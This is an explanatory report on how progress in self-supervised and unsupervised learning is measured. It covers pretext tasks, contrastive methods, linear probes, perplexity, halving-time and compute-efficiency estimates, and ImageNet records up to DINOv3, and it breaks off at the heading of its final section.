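# Measured rates of progress in self-supervised and unsupervised learning

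## What are unsupervised and self-supervised learning, and how is their success measured?

Unsupervised learning is machine learning from unlabelled data. Its most widely used form is self-supervised learning, where the training procedure hides or alters part of the data and the model learns to recover it. Developers of large language models rely on it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text before they adapt it to a task. Researchers use related methods on photographs, speech and video. These methods are attractive mostly because labelling takes human time, while raw text and images are plentiful.

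A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on average. The types of learning differ in where the right answers come from.

In supervised learning, people supply the targets. Someone labels a photograph "heron", and the network learns to output "heron". Weakly supervised learning uses loose descriptions that came with the data, such as a web caption that reads "a heron at our lake this morning". Unsupervised learning uses neither. A clustering algorithm, for instance, can sort a million photographs into groups of similar ones without a name for any group. Self-supervised learning is the kind of unsupervised learning that makes targets out of the data itself. For example, if a square is cut out of the heron photograph, the missing square becomes the target.

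### How the training tasks work

Researchers call such a made-up exercise a pretext task. Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues studied two early ones in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019). In the jigsaw task, a program cuts an image into nine patches and shuffles them, and the network has to identify the shuffle from a fixed list. In colourisation, the network receives only the brightness of each pixel and predicts its colour.

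For text, the usual task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "the heron stood in the", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually followed. The GPT models learn this way. BERT, a language model from Google, learned from a variant that hides about 15% of the tokens and has the network predict them using the words on both sides of each gap.

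He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, applied masking to images. Their method, MAE, splits a photograph into square patches and removes 75% of them at random. An encoder processes the remaining patches, and a small decoder then predicts the pixels of the missing ones. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values. MAE removes a much larger share of its input than BERT does because neighbouring patches look alike, so a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures, without learning much about what the picture shows.

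Contrastive learning works by comparison instead. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, each training step takes a batch of N images and makes two random views of every image by cropping, blurring and changing the colours. The network turns each of the 2N views into a list of numbers. For a view i, the other view j of the same image is the right match and all remaining views are wrong ones:

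loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(i, k)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every view k except i, sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Lowering this loss makes the lists for two views of the same image more similar and the lists for different images less similar.

Self-distillation does not use the wrong matches. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of one network, a student and a teacher, with a method named DINO. The copies receive different crops of an image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. Only the student learns directly. At each update, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the student's, with a weight of at least 0.996 on the old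 values, so the teacher follows the student slowly. The networks could collapse, giving the same output for every image, in which case they would agree perfectly but be useless. DINO avoids this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs and then sharpening them, two operations with opposing effects.

After training, researchers keep the backbone, the network that turns an input into features (a list of numbers that describes the input). They discard MAE's decoder and the small extra network whose output SimCLR uses to compute its loss. Two common backbones are ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 23 million parameters that produces 2,048 features per image, and the vision transformer (ViT), which processes image patches much as a language model processes tokens.

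### Why the training loss is a poor yardstick for images

People usually want a self-supervised network to learn features that help with other tasks. Success at the pretext task, such as reassembling jigsaws, does not guarantee this. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) recounts that early self-supervised networks were good at colourising or sharpening images but of little use for recognising what the images contained.

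Even within a single method, better performance on the training task can come with worse features. When Chen and colleagues altered images in only one way, their network matched views almost perfectly, but its features were poor. They suspected that the network could match two crops of one photograph by colour alone, because such crops tend to have similar colours. Kaiming He and colleagues made their network's task easier by removing patches in a regular grid instead of at random. The loss fell and the restored images looked sharper, but a simple classifier using the features scored 66.0%, compared with 73.5% for random removal.

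Losses from different methods can't be meaningfully compared, because MAE's loss is in squared pixel values and SimCLR's is in logarithms of probabilities. Even two SimCLR runs may not be comparable, because the loss depends on batch size. A network that could not tell any views apart would have a loss of ln(2N − 1), where N is the number of images in a batch. This is about 6.2 for a batch of 256 and 9.7 for a batch of 8,192, the smallest and largest sizes that Chen and colleagues used.

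Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, claim an exception. Their method trains a network so that its features for related views predict one another, and adds a term that pushes the features towards an even, bell-shaped distribution. They report that the training loss correlates strongly with the accuracy of a classifier built on the features, and propose using this loss to choose between models without labels.

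Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested a reduced version of the method on synthetic images generated from three known factors, and measured at every stage how well those factors could be read off the features. In nine of ten runs, readability rose and then dropped abruptly while the loss kept falling. In the runs that declined, picking the stage with the lowest loss reduced readability by a median of 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The counterexample is narrow, because the encoders were small and the decline vanished when the two views of an image shared their shape only in part. With the originally recommended weight on the extra term, three of ten runs declined. Kakati also studied changes within one run, whereas Balestriero and LeCun compared training configurations. Both findings may well be right, but a falling loss is not enough to show that a given network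 is still improving.

Other researchers compute statistics of the features, again without labels. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, checked seven such statistics against the accuracy of 260 vision models on six datasets. Intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which features vary, performed best. The reliability of all seven depended on the architecture and the training objective, which makes them harder to use for comparing methods that differ in those respects.

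### Tests that use labels

So the field mostly measures features by putting them to work on labelled data. There are four common tests.

A linear probe freezes the backbone and trains a single linear layer on its features to predict the classes of labelled images. If this simple classifier does well, the backbone's features must already separate the classes. The nearest-neighbour test needs no further training. It stores the features of the labelled images, finds those closest to a new image's features, and predicts the image's class by a vote among their labels. Caron and colleagues adopted this test because the results of linear probes and fine-tuning varied considerably with settings such as the learning rate. They found that using 20 neighbours worked consistently well.

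Fine-tuning continues training on labelled data with every parameter free to change, so it can correct weaknesses in the pretrained features that would lower a linear probe's score. Kaiming He and colleagues found that MAE reached 84.8% accuracy after fine-tuning with a one-block decoder and 84.9% with an eight-block decoder, but 65.5% and 73.5% under a linear probe. They attribute the probe's larger gap to the encoder's last layers, which specialise in pixels when the decoder is shallow. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers, while a linear probe leaves them unchanged. Few-label training is fine-tuning on a small part of the labels, typically 1% or 10%, to simulate the situation of a user who can afford only a few annotations.

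The choice of test can change which method scores higher. Caron and colleagues compared methods that all used a ResNet-50. OBoW scored higher than Barlow Twins with a linear probe (73.8% to 73.2%) but lower with nearest neighbours (61.9% to 66.0%).

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, tested 26 pretrained models under common settings and compared how each test ranked them. A correlation of 1 means two tests gave the same order. Linear probes and nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.99 once the features were normalised. Full fine-tuning agreed least with the other tests, with an average correlation of 0.79. The linear probe was the best general predictor of rankings on other datasets, at 0.85, but fine-tuning on 10% of the labels better predicted how models would perform when fine-tuned on other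 datasets.

By contrast, He and colleagues called probe and fine-tuning results "largely uncorrelated". The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because they varied the design of one method on one backbone. Their fine-tuning scores spanned less than three points, so there were only small differences to rank.

### ImageNet and its relatives

Most of these scores come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The full set has 14 million images in about 22,000 classes. The usual benchmark, ImageNet-1k, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first choice is correct.

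Years of work against one set of test images invite overfitting to it, so researchers also take a classifier trained on ImageNet and run it on other sets:

- ImageNet-V2: newly collected photographs of the same classes.
- ImageNet-ReaL: the original test images with reassessed labels.
- ImageNet-Rendition: paintings, cartoons and other stylised versions.
- ImageNet-Sketch: drawings of the classes.
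- ImageNet-Adversarial: photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong.
- ObjectNet: everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

All of these require one prediction per image, whereas dense tasks require one at every point. In segmentation, the model assigns a class to each pixel. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. In depth estimation, the model predicts how far away the scene is at each pixel.

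Classification accuracy can rise while performance on dense tasks, such as segmentation, gets worse, so an ImageNet score alone can miss the decline. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of image models from Meta, tracked both kinds of score through long training runs. Classification accuracy kept rising, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 training steps. In the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, it fell below its early level. The researchers had to add a new term to the loss to repair it.

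Labels are therefore used in testing even when training used none. A linear probe on ImageNet normally learns from all 1.28 million labels, so an accuracy "without labels" means only that the backbone was trained without them. Labels can also influence training. Siméoni and colleagues chose a schedule that let them keep training for as long as scores on such tests improved, and a tenth of their training used batches drawn only from ImageNet-1k. They did not use its labels, but people had chosen its photographs to show particular classes of object.

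### Held-out loss and perplexity for text

Language models that predict the next token are easier to compare because they all have the same target, the text as written. Researchers compute the loss on text that the model never trained on. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.

Suppose the held-out text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are ln 2, ln 4 and ln 8, their average is ln 4 (about 1.39), and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely options. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

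Perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens. The three probabilities multiply to 1/64. If another model splits the same text into six shorter tokens and also gives the whole a probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 2 rather than 4, though it predicted the text no better. A fair comparison needs the same text and either the same tokens or a correction for their length. It also needs the same task. BERT fills gaps using the words that follow, so its loss isn't comparable with GPT's.

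None of these scores measures the computation used in training, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total over a training run is its training compute. This total is useful to report alongside the score because one change can affect both. When He and colleagues kept placeholders for the missing patches out of MAE's encoder, training operations fell by a factor of 3.3 and linear-probe accuracy rose from 59.6% to 73.5%. Training time fell by somewhat less, a factor of 2.8.

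## How is a set of scores turned into a rate of progress?

Scores and dates show how fast results improve, but not why. A higher score may come from a better method or just from a bigger training run. To separate the two, researchers also need to know how much compute each training run used.

### Points a year and halving times

The simplest rate is the slope of a line through scores plotted against dates. If accuracy rises from 70% to 76% in three years, the rate is 2 percentage points a year. This measure treats a point as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which can't be right near the top, because accuracy stops at 100%.

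Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests of AI models into one scale of capability. They related capability to test scores with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose α is 1 and a model starts at 50%. If capability grows by one unit a year, the next four scores are 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3, although capability grows at a constant rate. Researchers call a test saturated when scores are this close to the maximum. The shape of the curve is uncertain, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the same data about as well. With that shape, the score would rise by the same number of points each year until it reached 100%, and then stop rising.

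Measuring the error instead of the accuracy removes part of the problem. If the error falls from e₁ to e₂ over t years, and by the same proportion every year, then

halving time = t × ln 2 / ln(e₁/e₂)

An improvement from 76% to 88% accuracy cuts the error from 24% to 12%. If it took three years, the halving time is three years. Going from 98% to 99% also halves the error, though it adds only one percentage point of accuracy.

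Some errors may be impossible to remove. If the answer key itself contains mistakes, a perfect model will score below 100%. To allow for this, a researcher can assume a floor f and subtract it from both errors:

halving time = t × ln 2 / ln((e₁ − f)/(e₂ − f))

With a floor of 6%, the errors in the example become 18% and 6%, and the halving time drops from 3 years to 1.9 years. With a floor of 10%, it drops to 1.1 years. The exact floor is usually unknown, and a wrong guess distorts the halving time more as the error gets closer to the floor.

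A language model's loss also has a floor, because nobody could predict every next word of a text. The part above the floor is the reducible loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, list published floors between 1.68 and 2.01. They used 1.9 and found that other values from 1.6 to 2.2 changed their results relatively little. But their networks were small, with losses far above the floor. For a model with a loss of 2.1, moving the floor from 1.9 to 1.7 would double the reducible loss.

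### Lines on a graph

Another method holds the score fixed and asks how much compute models needed to reach it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls this "lines on a graph". The researcher picks a score, finds models that reached it at different dates, and plots the logarithm of their training compute against the date. The slope of a line through the points gives the rate. If the compute needed fell from C₀ to C₁ over t years, then

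yearly factor R = (C₀/C₁)^(1/t)

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln R

A factor of 3 a year corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months, and a halving time of 8 months corresponds to a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year.

Papers report such rates in different units. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses doublings of efficiency per year, which is log₂ R. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the continuous rate, ln R, and converts a 9-month halving time into 0.92 a year. At that rate, efficiency grows by about 150% a year, not 92%, because e^0.92 is about 2.5.

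| Halving time | Yearly factor | Doublings a year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| 7.6 months | 3.0 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 3.32 | 2.30 |

The units also affect how uncertain an estimate looks. The 9-month figure for image classification has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. As a yearly factor, the same interval runs from 8 down to 1.4.

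The graph method avoids assumptions about how scores depend on compute, but it needs several models with nearly the same score and known compute, and there are seldom many of these. Ho, Denain and colleagues grouped models into narrow bands of capability, kept those that used less compute than any earlier model in the band, and fitted a line wherever at least three remained. The bands held between 6 and 12 models each. The estimated rate was a factor of 3 a year in one band and a factor of 400 a year in another that was only slightly higher on the capability scale.

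The choice of reference model affects the measured rate even with better data. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) looked for later models that matched three older ones. The halving time was 14.9 months with Megatron-LM as the reference, 5.9 months with GPT-2 and 6.9 months with Gopher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also describe how badly the method can fail. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with around 5 times less training compute. On a line through these two points, the compute needed for that performance falls by a factor of 5 in one month, which compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year.

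The comparison treats a difference between the two companies, which had different methods and data, as a change over time. Because the models were released a month apart, converting the difference to a yearly rate raises it to the twelfth power, which turns a factor of 5 into 244 million. Nobody believes that training became that much more efficient. If the releases had been a year apart, the same difference would have given a yearly factor of 5. A short interval also magnifies small mistakes. If someone overestimated the first model's compute by 50%, two equally efficient models released a month apart would appear to show progress of 1.5^12, or about 130 times a year. Spread over five years, the same mistake would add only about 8% to the yearly factor.

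Such mistakes are likely because developers often don't publish their training compute. Even published figures may be incomplete. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and researchers typically count only the small model's training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. On a graph this looks like a more than thirtyfold reduction in training compute, but DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT.

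### Statistical models of compute and date

A regression can use all the models at once, whatever score each of them reached. In its simplest form it is

ln(L − E) = ln A − a ln C − b(Y − Y₀)

where L is the loss, E the floor, C the training compute, Y the date and Y₀ a starting date. The exponent a measures how much extra compute lowers the loss. The coefficient b measures how much the loss falls each year at the same compute. One year of progress then helps as much as multiplying compute by e^(b/a), and the halving time is (a/b) × ln 2 years.

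Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a fuller version, with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so savings in parameters and in tokens multiply. If the parameters needed halve every 24 months and the tokens needed halve every 12, the compute needed halves every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

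Developers have tended to increase compute and improve methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell from past models how much each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to separate the two by first estimating the effect of compute from families of models that share one training recipe. They wrote capability as k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b now stands for the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the yearly factor is e^(Δb/k).

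Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect on the yearly factor. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, and yearly factors from about 20 down to 4. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowered the factor to 2.7. This k is probably too high, because newer models also had better methods, which makes compute look more useful than it was. A plain regression on compute and date gave a factor of 20. These figures come from largely the same scores, so the choice of method can affect the result more than the data does.

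Another weakness of the regression on compute and date is that it treats everyone who trained a model at a given date as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better methods than others, and that developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work.

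Suppose the developers with the best methods also use the most data. Their low losses come partly from their methods, but the regression doesn't include method quality, so it overestimates how much data helps. The yearly rate is calculated by dividing by that estimate, so it comes out too low. The opposite happens if developers with better methods use less data because they don't need as much to stay ahead. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and method quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and −0.5 produced 93%.

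It is hard to know which case is closer to reality. Whitfill notes that experiments with fixed methods put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and their colleagues estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, this would mean that they overstated the rate about ninefold, and that a halving time of 8 months should be six years. But Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the two exponents are hard to distinguish.

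### How much compute a lower loss is worth

When a new method reaches a lower loss than an old one with the same compute, the compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to increase to reach that lower loss. If reducible loss follows a power law in compute, the gain can be calculated in three steps.

1. With compute C, the old method has a reducible loss of A × C^(−a).
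2. The new method lowers this by a share r, to (1 − r) × A × C^(−a).
3. To match it, the old method needs compute C′ such that A × C′^(−a) = (1 − r) × A × C^(−a). Solving for the ratio gives

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C = (1/(1 − r))^(1/a)

With a = 0.05, lowering the reducible loss by 10% is equivalent to multiplying the old method's compute by (1/0.9)^20, or about 8. The gain is this large because doubling the old method's compute would lower its reducible loss by only 3.4%.

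The compute gain depends heavily on the exponent a. For the same 10% reduction in loss, an exponent of 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern transformer, gives a gain of about 3. An exponent of 0.154, which they quote from an earlier study, gives 2. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, lowers reducible loss by 4.6%, and put the gain at 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They describe their loss as falling roughly as compute to the power −1/20, but the simple formula with a = 0.05 gives a gain of only 2.6, and a would have to be about 0.024 to give 7.2. They calculated the gain numerically from separate terms for parameters and data, so the two results need not agree, but the gap shows that a small percentage reduction in loss can't be reliably converted into a compute gain without specifying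 the curve.

The rate also depends on whether the reported percentage is a change in perplexity or in loss. A 10% fall in perplexity lowers the loss by 0.105, whatever the starting perplexity. For a model with a loss of 3, that is a 3.5% reduction in loss.

### When the gain changes with compute

The formula gives the same gain at every amount of compute because both methods have the same exponent. On a plot of the logarithm of reducible loss against the logarithm of compute, the two methods are parallel lines, so the horizontal distance between them is constant.

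Now suppose that the old method has an exponent of 0.05 and the new one 0.06, and that they perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP. The lines cross there and then move apart. If f(C) is the gain when the old method uses compute C, the new method needs only C/f(C) to match it. Setting their reducible losses equal gives

f(C) = (C/10^18)^(1 − 0.05/0.06) = (C/10^18)^(1/6)

| Compute used by the old method | Gain with parallel lines (new loss 10% lower) | Gain with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06 |
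|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 8 | 0.3 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 8 | 1 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 8 | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 | 10 |

In the last column, the new method needs about three times as much compute as the old one at 10^15 FLOP, so someone who tested it at that scale would reject it. At 10^24 FLOP, it needs 90% less compute than the old one.

This can produce measured progress without any new invention. Suppose developers keep using the same new method but increase their compute fourfold every year. To match them, the old method's compute would have to grow by a factor of 4^(0.06/0.05), or about 5.3, each year, so the gain grows by a factor of 5.3/4, or about 32% a year. The rate also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain for one projected series of growing transformers against two references. Efficiency grew by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM,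 an older network that reads text one token at a time, but did not grow relative to an ordinary transformer.

### Training old and new methods again

The most direct way to find the compute-equivalent gain is to train both methods on the same data, with the same tuning effort, and compare how much compute each needs to reach a chosen loss. Repeating this at several sizes shows whether the lines are parallel. Since researchers decide how much compute each method gets, Whitfill's selection problem does not arise.

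Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured a rate of progress for image classifiers in 2020. They re-implemented popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. This means the compute needed halved every 15 months or slightly more over those seven years, close to the 16 months that *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* attributes to them.

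Gundlach and colleagues applied the approach to language models. They changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as its optimiser or its way of encoding word order, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They also trained networks of many sizes to compare slopes. The slopes were nearly the same for a modern transformer and one with older parts, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, while an LSTM's exponent was 0.067.

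Such a comparison is fair only if both methods perform near their best. For example, the published recipe for the LSTM included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. If a floor of 1.9 is subtracted from both losses, the LSTM's exponent implies that this difference is equivalent to about 8 times the compute. A researcher who had kept dropout could have mistaken the whole difference for progress in architecture.

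Gains measured one at a time also don't simply multiply. For four changes to the transformer, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but making all four changes together gave a gain of only 1.33. Because these experiments are expensive, researchers tend to run them at small scales. To estimate gains for the largest models, they have to extend the lines far beyond their measurements, where a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the gain.

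### Following the winners

Many estimates rely on record scores, and a record is partly luck. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine 1,000 programs that each guess the results of 20 coin tosses. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 18%. For m independent and equally good classifiers, the probability that the best one gets no more than x answers right is

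P(best ≤ x) = P(one classifier ≤ x)^m

The record score tends to rise as more people enter, even if nobody has a better method. If classifiers that are all truly 90% accurate are tested on 3,000 images, the best of 10 will score about 90.8% on average, and the best of 1,000 about 91.7%. If the number of entries grew from 10 to 1,000 over three years, the record would appear to improve by 0.3 points a year. With 50,000 test images, the best of 1,000 would exceed the true accuracy by only about 0.4 points, so the effect matters most for small tests and small differences between methods. Real classifiers also tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect. Still, Møllersen and Holsbø argue that the winner should score lower on new data, even if nobody overfitted to the old test.

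Published results have already gone through a similar selection, since authors usually highlight their best model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added another selection step by giving priority to the models with the lowest perplexity in papers that had ten or more. Selection that is equally strong every year makes all scores look better but leaves the slope about the same. Progress looks faster, however, if authors try more versions before publishing as the years go on.

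The rate also depends on which models count as the best. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 a year when they followed the models with the highest capability at each date, and about 9 when they followed the models that did best for the compute they used, though neither figure describes the typical model.

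## How fast have image features learned without labels improved?

The longest-running measure of progress in self-supervised image learning is linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 32.6% in March 2016, for a network trained to colourise photographs, to 88.4% in August 2025, for DINOv3. Researchers changed the training method, network, image resolution and data between those dates, so it helps to track results with a ResNet-50 backbone separately from those of the best self-supervised model of any size.

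### The record since 2016

Most of the ResNet-50 scores up to early 2021 come from a comparison in *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021). DINOv3's score is from Siméoni and colleagues, and the dates and remaining scores are from OpenCodePapers, a public leaderboard. A multiplier such as 4× means the network's layers are four times as wide. An ordinary supervised ResNet-50 scores 76.5%.

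| First published | Method | ResNet-50 | New record at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Colourisation | | 32.6% (AlexNet) |
| November 2016 | Split-Brain | | 35.4% (AlexNet) |
| August 2017 | Colourisation, improved | | 39.6% (ResNet-101) |
| July 2018 | CPC | | 48.7% (ResNet-101) |
| January 2019 | Rotation, repeated | | 55.4% (RevNet-50, 4×) |
| March 2019 | Local Aggregation | 60.2% | 60.2% (ResNet-50) |
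| November 2019 | MoCo | 60.6% | 68.6% (ResNet-50, 4×) |
| December 2019 | PIRL | 63.6% | |
| February 2020 | SimCLR | 69.3% | 76.5% (ResNet-50, 4×) |
| March 2020 | MoCo v2 | 71.1% | |
| June 2020 | BYOL | 74.3% | 79.6% (ResNet-200, 2×) |
| June 2020 | SwAV | 75.3% | |
| June 2020 | SimCLRv2 | 71.7% | 79.8% (ResNet-152, 3×) |
| March 2021 | Barlow Twins | 73.2% | |
| April 2021 | MoCo v3 | | 81.0% (ViT-L) |
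| November 2021 | iBOT | | 82.3% (ViT-L) |
| January 2022 | ReLICv2 | 77.1% | |
| April 2023 | DINOv2 | | 86.5% (ViT-g) |
| August 2025 | DINOv3 | | 88.4% (ViT-7B) |

The leaderboard keeps a paper's original date even for scores added in a later revision. The contrastive method CPC v2 reached 61.0% in the first version of its paper and 71.5% in the second, and the leaderboard dates both to 22 May 2019. If that date were right for the second score, CPC v2 would have beaten MoCo's widest network six months before MoCo appeared. The table therefore leaves out scores that the leaderboard marks as coming from a later version.

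Pretext tasks also predate the first row. In 2015, researchers trained networks to predict where one patch of an image lay relative to another, but the leaderboard has no ImageNet score from that year. Another group repeated the task in 2019 with a double-width ResNet-50, which scored 51.4%.

### What each method changed

The early methods differed mainly in what they hid from the network. Split-Brain had it predict some of an image's channels from the others, and the rotation task had it predict how far an image had been rotated. Scores also depended on the network used. Rotation scored 38.7% with AlexNet in March 2018 and 55.4% with a larger backbone ten months later.

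CPC and MoCo brought in contrastive learning. MoCo compares a network's features with those from a second network, whose weights slowly follow the first's. DINO later updated its teacher network in much the same way. SimCLR dropped the second network and used stronger image augmentations and large batches. MoCo v2 then added SimCLR's augmentations and small output network to MoCo.

BYOL adds a small network that predicts the features of one view of an image from those of another, and only the predicting side learns directly. It does this without comparing views of different images. SwAV sorts views into clusters and predicts one view's cluster from another view. It also introduced multi-crop, which adds several small crops of each image to the usual two large ones. SwAV scored 75.3% with multi-crop and 71.8% without it, so the extra crops added 3.5 points.

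Barlow Twins feeds two views of every image in a batch through the network and calculates a table of correlations C between the outputs for the first view and those for the second. The loss is

loss = Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ²

where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j. The first part is small when each output agrees across the two views. The second is small when different outputs are uncorrelated, so that they don't all carry the same information. In 300-epoch runs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the full loss gave 71.4%. With only the first part accuracy was 57.3%, and with only the second it was 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give.

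Barlow Twins scored lower than SwAV, so its progress was in simplicity rather than accuracy. Zbontar and colleagues trained it without a slow-moving copy of the network or a predictor. Its accuracy hardly changed when they cut the batch to 256 images, whereas SimCLR's falls by about 4 points.

The later records all use vision transformers. MoCo v3 applied contrastive learning to them. iBOT added a task to DINO's student-teacher training, in which the student receives an image with some patches masked and is trained to match the teacher's output for those patches. DINOv2 combined the DINO and iBOT losses with curated data and a network of 1.1 billion parameters, and DINOv3 enlarged the network to 6.7 billion.

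MAE's best linear-probe score was 76.6%, well below rival methods of the time. It did much better after fine-tuning, so it would feature more prominently in a history based on fine-tuned accuracy.

### Halving times

The formula for the halving time of an error, applied to the two series, gives these rates:

| Series and period | Error at start and end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, November 2019 to June 2020 | 39.4% to 24.7% | 11 months |
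| ResNet-50, June 2020 to January 2022 | 24.7% to 22.9% | 14 years |
| Any size, March 2016 to November 2019 | 67.4% to 31.4% | 3.3 years |
| Any size, November 2019 to June 2020 | 31.4% to 20.2% | 11 months |
| Any size, June 2020 to November 2021 | 20.2% to 17.7% | 7.4 years |
| Any size, November 2021 to April 2023 | 17.7% to 13.5% | 3.6 years |
| Any size, April 2023 to August 2025 | 12.7% to 11.6% | 18 years |

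With a ResNet-50, nearly 90% of the gain after MoCo came within seven months. No later ResNet-50 on the leaderboard beats ReLICv2's 77.1%. But many researchers had moved to vision transformers by 2022, so reduced effort may explain the plateau as much as a lack of room to improve.

Differences of a point or two between rows may come from training time alone. Barlow Twins gained 1.8 points from training for 1,000 epochs instead of 300.

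The halving time also depends on the starting point. From MoCo's ordinary ResNet-50 to DINOv2, the error fell from 39.4% to 13.5% in 3.4 years, a halving time of 2.2 years, but DINOv2 has nearly 50 times as many parameters. Starting from MoCo's widest network gives a halving time of 2.8 years. This is a better measure of progress at the frontier, though it still includes the effects of larger models, more data and sometimes higher resolution.

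For the last period, the table uses scores that Siméoni and colleagues measured under one protocol, 87.3% for DINOv2 and 88.4% for DINOv3. These give a halving time of 18 years, but small changes in the starting score or date change it considerably. DINOv2's own published scores range from 86.5% to 87.1%, depending on image resolution and on whether the network has registers, which are extra tokens that help keep its patch features clean. Starting from 86.5% would give 11 years. The version in the comparison had registers, which came out in September 2023, and counting from then gives 14 years. The random choice of the 50,000 test images also adds an uncertainty of about 0.4 points to the gain of 1.1 points, which would put the halving time anywhere from 13 to 29 years. All of these halving times imply much slower progress than before 2023.

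The same two models show much faster progress on some of the other test sets.

| Test set | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Halving time of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 87.3% | 88.4% | 18 years |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 89.9% | 90.4% | 32 years |
| ImageNet-V2 | 79.5% | 81.4% | 17 years |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 65.4% | 71.3% | 9 years |
| ImageNet-Adversarial | 81.7% | 86.9% | 4.8 years |
| ObjectNet | 66.4% | 79.0% | 3.4 years |
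| ImageNet-Rendition | 81.1% | 91.1% | 2.1 years |

Progress was slow on the three sets of ordinary photographs and mostly fast on the sets with unusual ones. How much the improvement in image features appears to have slowed therefore depends on the test set, from almost stopping in the first row to not slowing at all in the last.

### The ceiling near 90%

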